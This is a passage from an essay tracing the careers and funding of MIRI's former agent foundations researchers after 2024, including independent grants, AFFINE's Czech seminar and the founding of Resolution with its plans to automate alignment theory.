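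In Kosoy's version a hypothesis does not have to be complete. For each arm it gives only a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and on every round an adversary may choose any distribution from the set. Let *V* be the average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, whatever the adversary did. Over *T* rounds the learner's regret is

regret = *T* × *V* − (expected total reward)

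Kosoy had already shown that for a large class of these problems, the regret need only grow in proportion to the square root of *T*. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total regret is about ten times as large, so the loss per round falls to a tenth. That earlier result didn't limit how long the learner's calculations might take. Kosoy and Pathak found that a reasonably fast algorithm does almost as well in the special case where the rewards and constraints are all linear. They also showed that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems where nobody has found one.

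They rightly call this "a small step". But the problem is recognisably the one that *Embedded Agency* posed, of reasoning about a world too large to model in full, and the paper cites reflective oracles as one source of recent progress on the puzzle about Alice and Bob. Kosoy and Appel stayed in the field. They publish in the vocabulary of mainstream learning theory, which should make their results easier for university mathematicians to judge than most of MIRI's work.

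### Garrabrant and Demski

MIRI announced in June 2024 that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, and wrote that the team would "continue their work as independent researchers". Garrabrant and Demski seem to have done that for about two years.

Little is on record of Garrabrant's work in those years. The main item is *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, December 2024), which is about how to describe causes at several levels of detail at once. It seems to be only limited evidence that the research continued without a break, given who contributed what. Garrabrant had conceived the framework and first proved its main theorem in earlier work, most likely the 2021 paper on finite factored sets. M. G. Mayer recast those ideas and found a more elegant proof, and M. Wache wrote most of the text. Eisenstat had contributed early ideas and examples.

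The paper shows that other people were developing Garrabrant's ideas, but it gives much less evidence of what Garrabrant was doing after June 2024. The next clear sign of that is from 2026, when Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* listed Garrabrant as one of five members, with Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. People from the British AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution, a nonprofit, to look for stronger assurance that advanced AI will be safe.

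Demski planned to continue much the same research on trust and self-modification. In November 2025 he published *Condensation*, a review meant to popularise Eisenstat's theory of how concepts form. He was therefore still studying a former colleague's work closely more than a year after the team ended, and some months before they joined Resolution.

### Did Eisenstat and Fallenstein leave in 2024?

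Eisenstat's own path is less clear, because MIRI still had him and Fallenstein on its staff page in May 2026.

In December 2024, five months after the parting, MIRI's website still wrongly listed Garrabrant and Demski as full-time research staff. Eisenstat's biography, MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat*, was still online in August 2026 with its 2024 wording. It includes the statement that he "currently works on logical uncertainty" and omits the theory of concepts that Demski had reviewed nine months earlier.

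But an old biography is poor evidence of who employs someone, and by May 2026 someone at MIRI had clearly revised the staff list. It no longer included Garrabrant, Demski, Benson-Tilsen or Gretta Duleba, the former communications manager, who had left only around the start of that year. If Eisenstat and Fallenstein were still listed by mistake, then whoever removed Duleba within a few months had overlooked them for almost two years.

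Eisenstat's name on the revised page makes it roughly 83% likely that he stayed, if staying and leaving were equally likely beforehand and an editor would miss a long-departed researcher one time in five. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and the June 2024 newsletter, which referred to the team as a whole, is some evidence that he left. An unpaid affiliation would also explain why the page lists him.

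MIRI kept some technical research going. In late 2025 it told donors that it continued "to support a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* doesn't name the researchers. They could be Eisenstat and Fallenstein, but they may instead be Max Harms and Brian Abeyta, whom MIRI also employed as researchers.

MIRI probably kept Eisenstat and Fallenstein when it broke up the team and parted with the others, and Eisenstat probably moved to Resolution in the summer of 2026. If so, Eisenstat may never have had to live on grants as Demski did. Fallenstein has no other position on record and probably still works at MIRI.

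### Benson-Tilsen and smarter humans

Benson-Tilsen left alignment research. His profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, describes him as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years at MIRI he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doesn't think anybody alive is.

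He joined the staff in June 2017, so seven years there would have ended in June 2024, when the team did. The dates fit well but aren't conclusive, because a journalist may have rounded the number, and he had worked with MIRI on *Logical Induction* before it hired him. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is not connected with UC Berkeley. It argues publicly for editing the genes of human embryos and studies how to do it safely. Its other founder, Rachel Reid, runs events, including a summit in June 2025 that drew more than 100 people.

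The end of the team probably didn't cause Benson-Tilsen's move to germline engineering. In his spring 2025 appeal on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he wrote that he had been studying the field for three years, which means he started in about 2022, when he was still at MIRI. He was living on his savings when he wrote the appeal, so he didn't move for the money either.

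His argument, which is close to the one Soares and Yudkowsky had reached, is that alignment is probably too hard for the present generation, so people should delay AGI and meanwhile bring up a generation that can solve it. He thinks gene editing is the only way to greatly raise intelligence that is likely both to work and to be feasible soon. He also thinks that people with enough ability might solve the technical problem faster than the political one, because ten geniuses in a basement could in principle work out alignment, while stopping AGI research means persuading a great many people.

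The technology may come too late. Benson-Tilsen expects it to be feasible within 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045 counting from 2025. Children born then would be old enough to do research between about 2050 and 2065, whereas MIRI's own researchers had given a median date of about 2032 for AGI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AGI may well come first, but thinks there is a substantial chance that it won't, and that the benefit in that case justifies the effort. The law is another obstacle. According to Mother Jones, every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts the editing of embryos.

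Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, raised a different worry on Manifund, that very clever people might choose to build powerful AI instead of making it safe. Kennedy feared that the gifted mathematician John von Neumann might have done that. The objection seems serious because the plan needs the new generation to have good judgment about AI as well as high intelligence, and Kennedy understood personality to be harder to predict from genes than intelligence.

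Hänni, now on the Resolution team, was another supporter and argued that humanity should keep becoming smarter itself instead of building a superhuman AI. So a researcher can hold much of Benson-Tilsen's view and still work on agent foundations.

### How many stayed

Five of the nine people in the table still work on agent foundations: Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat at Resolution, and Kosoy and Appel at CORAL. Taylor returns to it occasionally. Hubinger and Benson-Tilsen changed subject, but both still work on the danger that brought them to MIRI. Critch has mostly left research to run a company, though nobody in the table has clearly given up research entirely.

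The current work of three of the five is less certain. The evidence that Appel is at CORAL is the undated request for donations. Hubinger described his own work in 2023 and Critch described his in 2022, so either may have changed direction since.

A larger problem is that the count leaves people out. Marcello Herreshoff, who came to MIRI from Google with Eisenstat in 2017, has no documented next position. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate like Kosoy, co-founded a company called Aligned AI, but MIRI's one-line entry gives no dates or subject. MIRI described its own list of research staff as incomplete, and there were also contractors and interns. People who still publish about agents are easier to find than those who took ordinary programming jobs, who may leave no public record. Five out of nine is therefore probably too high a share for everyone who ever did theory at MIRI. If the count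 missed five people who moved to other work, the share would be five out of fourteen, or 36%.

Members of MIRI's last agent foundations team were much more likely to stay in the field than the research fellows who left earlier. Of the five full-time theorists on MIRI's old staff page, three are now at Resolution, Benson-Tilsen changed subject, and Fallenstein is probably still at MIRI. None of the three research fellows who left earlier still works mainly on agent foundations. This is surely partly because Critch and Hubinger left for jobs they had chosen, while Garrabrant and Demski lost jobs in a subject they wanted to keep studying.

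## The case for working independently, and its costs

An independent researcher can choose a question, discuss it in public and change it without asking an employer. Abram Demski got most of these freedoms after leaving MIRI, but it took him about a year to arrange his funding. Sam Eisenstat had much larger grants, and some of that money went through MIRI.

### Choosing one's own questions

The participant who drafted an open letter against ending the team later dropped it, and explained why in the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter. The participant argued that in an institution of their own, the researchers could raise money, manage themselves, set their own agendas and have "budget sovereignty", while at MIRI they would be "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work".

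An employer who expects a line of research to fail may still fund it for a while, but will probably cut it first when priorities change. The researchers may also spend a lot of time defending it, and Demski had already lost much of the first half of 2024 this way.

The same participant was trying to find the researchers a fiscal sponsor and advising them on forming an organisation. The team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. Another commenter replied that they shouldn't try hard to agree on an agenda. The commenter thought it would be a good sign if their interests converged as they explored, but that this shouldn't be the aim, and that for now an umbrella organisation could host people who each followed their own ideas. The first participant mostly agreed. Both wanted shared administration, so neither was recommending that the researchers do their own fundraising,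 as Demski would soon have to.

Their preference makes sense in a field where nobody knows which idea will work. Suppose that five researchers follow five separate ideas, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one idea succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

To do as well on a single idea, the five would have to raise its chance of success from 10% to 41% by working together. Collaboration is unlikely to help that much when the hard part is finding the right definition.

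The team's ideas were surely not independent, since its members had worked on the same problems in the same place for years. Suppose there is an even chance that they share a mistaken assumption that would sink all five ideas, and that otherwise each idea has a 20% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.34

Separate searches still look good on these made-up numbers. But this is an argument for letting researchers choose their questions, which MIRI could have done without anyone leaving. MIRI had already done so to a large extent. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames and finite factored sets there while Demski's main interest was trust and self-modification.

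### Working in the open

In his August 2024 post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that MIRI had left him feeling "somewhat burned-out" about highly secretive work. People there had always assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what that would be. He also thought that secrecy slowed the research by cutting off feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

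The complaint about feedback seems especially strong for this kind of research. An engineer working in secret can still run the program and see whether it crashes. Someone trying to find the right concept of trust has no such test, and depends on other people to notice that a definition is empty or that economists solved the problem decades ago. A few colleagues can do some of this, but they tend to miss the same things.

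MIRI kept results private by default in case they helped someone build more powerful AI, and independent researchers have no good substitute for the private discussions it allowed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues for a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", where the best researchers can share dangerous ideas with one another. It adds that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect. Demski accepted that some work should stay secret, by which he roughly meant dangerous research on making AI more capable. A theorem about when one agent can trust another is very different from that kind of research, so he probably gave up little safety by working in public.

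He warned that his plans for openness might depend on his future employer. He was applying for jobs as well as grants that summer, so he became independent partly by choice and partly because that was the option left after MIRI ended the team.

### The first year's money

Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of people paying him because they valued the work, without his having to justify it regularly in grant applications.

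His highest tier was $50 a month, and a commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make a salary. He later put his budget at $144,000 a year, or $12,000 a month, which would take 240 people paying $50 each. Other commenters told him to add higher tiers, and one person promptly signed up at $500. By the end of the year the account brought in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of his budget.

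Demski initially had less success with grants. He wrote in a funding request, drafted in December 2024 and later posted on Manifund, that he had applied to two funds in mid-summer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $10,000 early on and then rejected his application. The Long-Term Future Fund had still not given him a definite answer when he drafted the request. Even if Patreon had paid him $2,000 every month from August to December, he would have received about $20,000 from these sources in the half-year after leaving MIRI, compared with $72,000 at his budgeted rate.

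Demski believed he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere but asked for 60% of that, or $124,800 for a year of full-time work, plus $19,200 for health insurance for two people. At his full rate the salary would have been $208,000, so he was in effect giving up $83,200 a year to do his own research. He worked in an office that took up half of his bedroom.

He held the request back because he had found a private donor elsewhere. He and the donor spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer the gift with taxes in mind. They chose Manifund after all, and he posted the request in mid-2025 with a goal of $100,000, the sum he expected from that donor. Fiscal sponsors handle this kind of problem, but MIRI had decided not to be one for the team.

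### How a grant works

Researchers post public applications on Manifund, and donors decide whether to fund the work. Some donors are "regrantors", experts who give away money entrusted to them by Manifund. Manifund's staff check that the project is legitimate, legal and in line with its mission, then release the money to an account the researcher can withdraw from. According to Manifund (2025), its regrantors in AI safety each get a budget of at least $100,000 and can quickly make grants of $5,000 to $50,000. A grant of that size would last someone on Demski's budget between two weeks and four months.

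The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs larger rounds, usually one a year. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software turns their estimates into recommended grants, which the donor can adjust. While a round is under way, an applicant may get a smaller "speculation grant", such as Demski's $10,000. This grant guarantees that the evaluators can consider the application, and the fund later deducts it from any main grant. The fund designed the system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable, which should help research that few people feel able to judge.

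Independent researchers have little reporting to do. Manifund asked Demski for an update on his project, and he replied in January 2026 with a short note, *Understanding Trust Project Update*. Chi Nguyen, who also had a project on the site, filed a final report with sections on results, changes from the original plan and spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* argues that US federal science agencies discourage risky research and burden scientists with paperwork by tying grants to milestones. Demski's donors did not tie his funding to milestones. He told them that he was confident of spending at least three months on trust and self-modification, and put a 75% chance on these topics taking up at least 60% of his year. He also promised to return part of the money if he took a job before the year was over.

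A grant's short term constrains a researcher more than its reporting rules do. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round took applications until late April and was due to announce its decisions in September. A researcher whose one-year grant ends in December would have to apply for the next one in April, with less than four months of results to show, and would be tempted to pick a question that will produce a paper by spring. But Demski warned donors that research this abstract often takes decades to reach an application.

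His output shows a little evidence of this effect. He called his second paper since leaving MIRI an "incremental improvement" on the first. But professors with permanent jobs write incremental papers too, and he had less reason to hurry than most grantees. By January 2026 he had funding for the whole year and was raising money for 2027.

### The grants on record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommended grants. Its list and Demski's own account give these sums for members of the 2024 team:

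| Recipient | When | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat | 2024 | $103,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Eisenstat | 2025 | $593,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Eisenstat | 2026 | $500,000 | Dustin Moskovitz ($435,000) and Jaan Tallinn ($65,000) |
| Demski | 2024 | $10,000 | Speculation grant |
| Demski | By December 2024 | About $2,000 a month | Patreon supporters |
| Demski | Mid-2025 | $100,000 (expected) | One private donor |

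Eisenstat's grants total almost $1.2 million. They are for a "research program", so they may pay for other people too. Kosoy's group spent roughly $200,000 per researcher, and at that rate the 2025 grant would support three people for a year.

Tallinn funded Eisenstat through charities, including MIRI. MIRI shared the 2024 and 2025 grants with Ashgro, another charity, and is to receive the 2026 grant alone. This looks a lot like the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI considered for the whole team and turned down. It may also better explain why MIRI still listed Eisenstat on its staff page in May 2026. He was probably attached to MIRI in some way while his funding came at least partly from his own grants.

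His income depended a good deal on who was judging. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), his first grant came entirely from a three-person panel with a special interest in freedom, and the main panel of six recommended nothing. A year later the main panel recommended $251,000, as the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records. Two of the panel's six members that year were Nate Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

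The fund published totals for each panel but not for each person, so Soares and Bourgon may have supported the grant, opposed it or taken no part. In any case, a theorist seeking money outside MIRI could still be judged by MIRI's leaders, because the field has few large donors and they rely on a small circle of advisers. Leaving his employer also made Demski heavily reliant on one donor.

No public record shows how Garrabrant supported himself. He is missing from the fund's list for 2024 to 2026, but so is Demski, who received $10,000, so the list evidently omits some early payments to applicants whom the fund later turned down. Garrabrant may have received a payment like that, or relied on a private donor or savings. The fund also supported the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which was set up to fund and host this kind of research and could have passed money on to him.

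### Did they publish more openly?

Besides the two papers, Demski ran a project in spring 2025 with four students from AI Safety Camp, a training programme, and held weekly meetings that outsiders could ask to join. That November he attended Inkhaven, a writing residency, and published a post every day, many on subjects he had wanted to write about for some time.

The contrast with his years at MIRI is smaller than it looks. By December 2024 he already had 217 posts on LessWrong and 19 academic-style papers, some of them from before he joined MIRI's staff in 2017. He had drafted the first of his two new papers in 2024. Inkhaven is built around daily writing, so he might have written as much there on a MIRI salary. But he told donors that there were "many unpublished results and ideas" about trust and self-modification, and that his main aim for 2025 was to publish some of them. That backlog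 is consistent with his complaint about secrecy, though many researchers accumulate one without a secrecy policy.

Demski's work with the four students provides some direct evidence for the value of feedback. He credited them with helping to improve his paper, and two of them became co-authors. He had also meant to publish recordings of their meetings as a guide to his research, but by January 2026 he had put only two online, because he dislikes listening to himself and found the editing hard. Somebody else could have edited them if he had been working in an organisation.

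Garrabrant shows no similar increase. One researcher out of two is not enough to show that independence makes people more open, especially since Demski had announced beforehand that he wanted to be more open.

### Did they keep their freedom?

Demski's plans for 2025 included work on language models, which he gave a 75% chance of taking at least 30% of his time. He didn't write up his main ideas on the subject until January 2026. By then he had placed most of his hope in Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which his funding request had not mentioned. So he moved further into theory during the year, and there is no sign that a donor objected. This is good evidence that a grant can leave a researcher free to change direction as the work develops.

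Demski had less control over whether anyone would join him, because he had no employer to hire colleagues and had to recruit through programmes that other people ran. In his request he wrote that, apart from his students, he knew of nobody else still working on trust and self-modification in this tradition. He hoped to mentor students in 2025 through MATS, a research training programme. It didn't take him that year, but he got a place for the summer of 2026.

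In 2026 he gave up independence anyway and joined Resolution with Eisenstat and Garrabrant. He probably did not need the money, since he had funding for the whole year and savings or other resources to last him beyond it. He and his new colleagues tried to keep some of their freedom. Gillen wrote on the team's behalf that joining did not mean endorsing everything else Resolution did, and that they expected to disagree at times with its other priorities.

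## The case for a shared organisation: AFFINE and Resolution

Since 2024, two projects have tried to bring former MIRI researchers together in one organisation. AFFINE raised too little money to do this and turned mainly to teaching newcomers. Resolution has up to $160 million and employs Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant. But its founders are preparing for superintelligence within a few years, and the new team doubts that its own research will be of much use by then.

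### What a common home offers

An employer can hire people for the fundraising, recruiting and editing that Demski had to do himself after leaving MIRI. It can also give newcomers jobs, while a researcher on a one-year grant can do little more than mentor them.

Resolution argued at its launch that science moves fastest when talented researchers work in the same building and talk regularly. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that share ideas every six months will do so only six times before it arrives. Its main example comes from the two groups that founded it. Timaeus studies how neural networks learn, and its theory might show when to intervene in training to change a model's behaviour, but not which behaviour to aim for. Irving's former colleagues at the British AI Security Institute work on scalable oversight, ways to supervise an AI on tasks that people can't check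 unaided. Scalable oversight could provide that target, but it works badly unless someone knows which habits a model is likely to pick up.

A large organisation also gives donors one large recipient to fund and can spread the cost of good security over many projects. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their strongest models from outside groups that can't keep the models secure. A researcher working from home, as Demski did in half of a bedroom, is very unlikely to meet that standard.

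Researchers can get some of these benefits without a common employer. A fiscal sponsor can handle the accounts, and a yearly retreat can bring people together. Daily contact with specialists in other fields and access to expensive AI are much harder to arrange. Theorists who work at a whiteboard seem to need the AI less than other alignment researchers, unless it becomes good at their kind of theory.

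### AFFINE's grants

After MIRI parted with the team, AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. Someone involved later reported in the discussion under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that AFFINE had received only fairly small sums and that researchers would probably keep applying for funding individually.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants to AFFINE in 2025, $165,000 for "technical research" and $79,000 for "algorithm design". The total of $244,000 would cover Demski's budget for about 20 months. In the same round the fund recommended $258,000 for research led by one person, John Wentworth, and $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme. The fund's main panel contributed only $43,000 of AFFINE's money, and most of the rest came from the panel with a special interest in freedom.

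AFFINE applied on behalf of several people but got less than some individuals did. The evaluators may have found it easier to judge a theorist with a long record than a new organisation, or AFFINE may have asked for less. Either way, the grants are evidence against a shared host making researchers easier to fund, at least when the host is small and new.

The fund's list does not name the researchers the grants supported. Garrabrant is the most likely recipient among the 2024 team, because Eisenstat had his own grant and Demski had a private donor. That is only an argument by elimination, and the money could have gone to people who had left MIRI earlier. "Algorithm design" doesn't obviously match any project the 2024 team has described.

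Both grants went through Ashgro, a charity that also received half of Eisenstat's 2025 grant and all of a $140,000 grant to CORAL, Kosoy's group. Ashgro was therefore already providing these researchers with much of the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI had declined to provide. They needed AFFINE for reasons other than accounting.

### A month in the Czech countryside

By early 2026 AFFINE had a different plan, which was to bring about 35 people to a country house in the Czech Republic for a month to study the hardest parts of the alignment problem. It requested donations for this on Manifund in *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). Benson-Tilsen had mentored the project's leader, Mateusz Bagiński, during a research fellowship in 2024. The organisers wanted more people who could attempt the problem later, explain it to governments or start organisations.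 They did not expect the month itself to produce promising new research.

They asked for $179,520 for the month and up to $1,616,120 to follow it with a year-long fellowship for about ten of the participants. A private funder paid for the month.

Thirty people attended, from 28 April to 28 May. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Hänni, but the organisers thought there were too few good mentors for the usual arrangement, in which each student follows one, so participants mostly taught each other. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers also believed people rethink an idea when they have to teach it. At first participants kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, because they didn't believe their output would go unjudged. AFFINE reported that it solved this by telling them it wanted ambitious theory and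 nothing they could finish in a month.

Johannes C. Mayer, who later mentored at the seminar, had criticised the plan on Manifund. He thought the organisers had no model of what makes someone good at alignment research. In his experience, students avoid the real problem by reading or studying linear algebra, which may be hard but gives them a clear path to follow. He said they need to learn how to keep working when there is no obvious next step. Bagiński replied that the seminar and the first months of the fellowship were for understanding the problem, and that the most promising people could pick up those skills over the rest of the year, though he didn't expect most of them to succeed even then.

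That reply depends on the fellowship, which had not started by the summer of 2026. Benson-Tilsen had warned that without longer support, some of the month's work might be wasted. The organisers likewise estimated that the seminar alone had 44% of the full programme's value. They thought another $60,000 for a minimal fellowship would raise this to 70%, though one of them later said the estimate for a very tight budget was too high.

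A month after the seminar, participants gave it average scores of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

The ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and found it absorbing, but weak evidence that they became better at research. Participants had applied for this kind of seminar, and AFFINE reported no comparison group. Participants rated the long-term effect on their productivity after only a month, so that rating is a forecast. AFFINE wrote that the numbers don't matter and that people can fool themselves by staring at them. The figure for contacts is more useful because it describes something people did, and it suggests that the seminar created a real network.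 A better test of the teaching would be to count how many participants are working on foundational questions in two years, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and still hopes to start a longer fellowship. In the long run it wants to build a hub that creates and supports research organisations. In mid-2026 its three core organisers were asking for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. AFFINE may well help to supply new theorists, but it has not become an employer for MIRI's former agent foundations researchers.

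### Resolution's money and structure

Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist at the British AI Security Institute, launched Resolution in June 2026 with six colleagues. One was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. The founders first called the organisation Sequent, but renamed it two weeks later because a friend of theirs had just started a company with that name.

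The founders want better reasons to trust an AI before anyone trains a superintelligent one. The methods AI companies use may work well in tests, but the companies can't explain when those methods will fail, and nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar argument for agent foundations in 2014. Resolution responds by pursuing many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, any of which could fail, and using AI to speed them all up.

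Resolution hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million at first. In July, it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base grant alone is about 19 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2024. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while Demski and one willing donor had needed about six months to arrange his.

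This is much better evidence than AFFINE's grants that a shared organisation can raise money. But the founders had led research at large AI companies and in government, and they were proposing to automate research just as AI was becoming good at mathematics. The five agent foundations theorists gained access to this money by joining people the donor already wanted to fund, and they could not have expected anything like the same reception if they had set up their own organisation.

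Resolution also has only one donor for now, so its staff depend on a single source of money, as Demski did in 2025. It hopes to find other donors once it has shown some success.

The organisation calls its structure federated. A handful of research directors report to Irving and have "substantial autonomy" over what their groups study, whom they hire and what culture they build. The aim is to keep small groups focused and independent while they share engineers, security and computing power. This is close to the umbrella organisation that commenters wanted for the MIRI team in 2024. Those commenters also hoped the researchers would control their own budgets, which the launch plan does not mention.

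### The agent foundations team

Gillen, Hänni and the three former MIRI researchers plan to continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Gillen recommended *Embedded Agency* as the best account of most of their reasons for this. One project builds on condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, another is about trust and legitimacy, and a third is about finding better foundations for game theory. They also want plenty of time for exploration. Gillen thinks researchers need curiosity as well as fear of extinction, because without curiosity they easily drift away from the deep confusions they set out to resolve.

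The team expected to recruit other experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a sixth member or a paper, which is unsurprising after about three months.

Resolution said at its launch that it did not intend to recruit people who still needed much mentoring. It admitted that hiring experienced researchers might leave fewer people to train them, and called this effect unwelcome. The agent foundations team's plan to take juniors suggests either that Resolution changed its mind or that its groups really can set their own hiring policy. AFFINE's seminars could provide some of the recruits, since Demski and Hänni have already taught at one.

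It isn't obvious what Resolution wants from this team. Its launch plan listed agent foundations under game theory, and Resolution expected to be able to apply some of the field's deep ideas to existing language models. Its example of how theory might help was debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Game theory may show that the best debate strategies are honest, but this doesn't help if training never produces them. Researchers who study equilibria and researchers who study learning would have to solve this together.

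The team would welcome a practical use of that kind as a by-product, but Gillen wants a new theory of minds that people could use to reason about a superintelligence after it has learned, modified itself and dealt with other agents for a long time.

### Can AI do this kind of theory?

Irving thinks theoretical research may be unusually easy to automate. He says AI models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, according to Reed's (2026) summary for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Resolution cited an AI system's recent disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as evidence that the time had come for such automation.

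AFFINE's organisers agree that AI has become very good at problems like that one, which have a precise statement and a clear test for success. They expect it to keep improving faster on such problems than on those where nobody knows the right question. They think alignment is mostly the second kind of problem, so progress will come to depend on the few people who can find good questions. They add that it is very hard for people to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves.

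The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Resolution also wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models lack the judgment of the best human researchers. It wasn't confident that automation would work in time, but it argued that anyone who believes in AGI must believe that machines can learn this judgment too. Irving thinks people worry too much that AI will stay much worse at tasks without clear answers than at tasks with them.

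How much the gap matters depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose AI can help with a share *p* of the work and makes that share *s* times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes writing and checking proofs ten times faster, and that work takes up 30% of a theorist's time, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast. If it takes up 70%, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. MIRI's theorists wrote of spending years becoming less confused, so 30% seems closer to their share.

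This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because proofs also help people find definitions. The program that takes five dollars instead of ten looks sensible until someone works through Löb's theorem and sees what it will do. An AI that finds such a flaw in an hour would let a theorist throw out bad definitions much faster. Demski's experience also suggests that AI can speed up the work. AFFINE quotes him as having found that the model Claude 4.8 was past "some sort of tipping point" and that he could now "just keep going and keep making progress". His report is relevant because he is one of the people whose work AFFINE's argument is about, but a fluent, mistaken assistant might also make a researcher feel that he was making progress.

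Resolution guards against false progress mainly by checking its work with both theory and experiment. Agent foundations can seldom use experiments as a check. An experiment might show that a language model behaves as if it trusts its successor, but it can't show that a definition of trust is the right one. Automated research therefore seems likely to help this team with proofs sooner than with choosing what to prove. Gillen wrote only that it was unclear how much AI would help but that the team should try.

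### Faster AI and the case for delay

When the team decided to join, Gillen worried that attempts to automate alignment research would also help people build more powerful AI. His best guess was that Resolution would make good use of existing models and avoid research that improves them in general. Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions with the team about this.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, has a stronger version of the same worry. He argued that an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are very similar goals. A commenter asked whether the same objection would also apply to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, which Ngo had previously favoured.

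As precautions, Resolution does not plan any large training runs and will review work that could have harmful uses before publishing it. Much of the automation it describes is ordinary engineering, such as writing better instructions for coding tools and getting one model to check another's work. AI companies already have far more people doing this, so Resolution would probably add little.

But Resolution also wants to collect data on how experts choose problems, so that models can develop better research judgment. Agent foundations needs this kind of help most, but a method that taught such judgment would also be valuable to anyone trying to build a stronger AI. Gillen's worry therefore becomes more serious the better the plan works for this team.

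Gillen ranks work to delay superintelligence above technical safety research in general, and thinks most AI safety work, including the team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. MIRI's leaders hold a similar view and ended their agent foundations team. But Gillen concluded that there is still value in "continuing to chip away" at the knowledge alignment will need, which makes sense if other people are working on delay.

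Irving also wants governments to slow AI down now. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it found only reasons why alignment is hard. A proof that some approach can't work might therefore help the case for delay. Agent foundations could plausibly supply such a proof, since MIRI's earlier work often showed that an attractive definition fails.

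The founders' forecast is still awkward for the team, because if most of Resolution expects to have three years, a project that may take twenty will look like a poor use of money, as it eventually did to MIRI's leaders. Resolution has acknowledged that safety researchers at AI companies get drawn into urgent work and that its own researchers could be too. It hopes to prevent this with a culture that values many different approaches.

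The team is also cheap. Even at $400,000 per researcher, twice what CORAL spent, five people would cost $2 million a year, or less than 2% of the base grant. That makes an early cut unlikely, although MIRI cut its theorists despite their low cost.

### Ngo's withdrawn job offer

In the summer of 2026 Resolution offered Ngo a job as an agent foundations researcher, and he signed. He then told Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, about a politics curriculum he ran, and suggested holding the next round before he started work. Ngo says its topics include racial differences in IQ, anti-white racism and the feminisation of academia, along with psychoanalysis and many rationalist essays. Hoogland and Murfet withdrew the offer. Irving later told Ngo that he was more concerned about Ngo's Twitter posts, which he feared might put off academics new to alignment. He said he would have done the same over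 equivalent left-wing posts.

Resolution's reasons are known only through Ngo. He gave the organisation credit for making the offer when it already had some idea that he was controversial. He objected partly because he thinks leaders of research organisations have a duty to protect free inquiry. His second objection rests on his view that the same principles govern agents of every size, from minds to nations, so a theorist of agency can learn from economics, sociology and politics. If so, an organisation nervous about politics would be a worse place to study agency.

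Ngo fears that Resolution, with so much money and such broad hiring, will become the "rallying point" for principled alignment research while allowing a narrower range of thought than the field needs. He would not have minded much if it had been a small group with a fixed programme. Months earlier, when AFFINE's organisers proposed to select "decent team players", he had objected that this was a bad way to find great scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. So his concern about how institutions choose people began before he lost this job.

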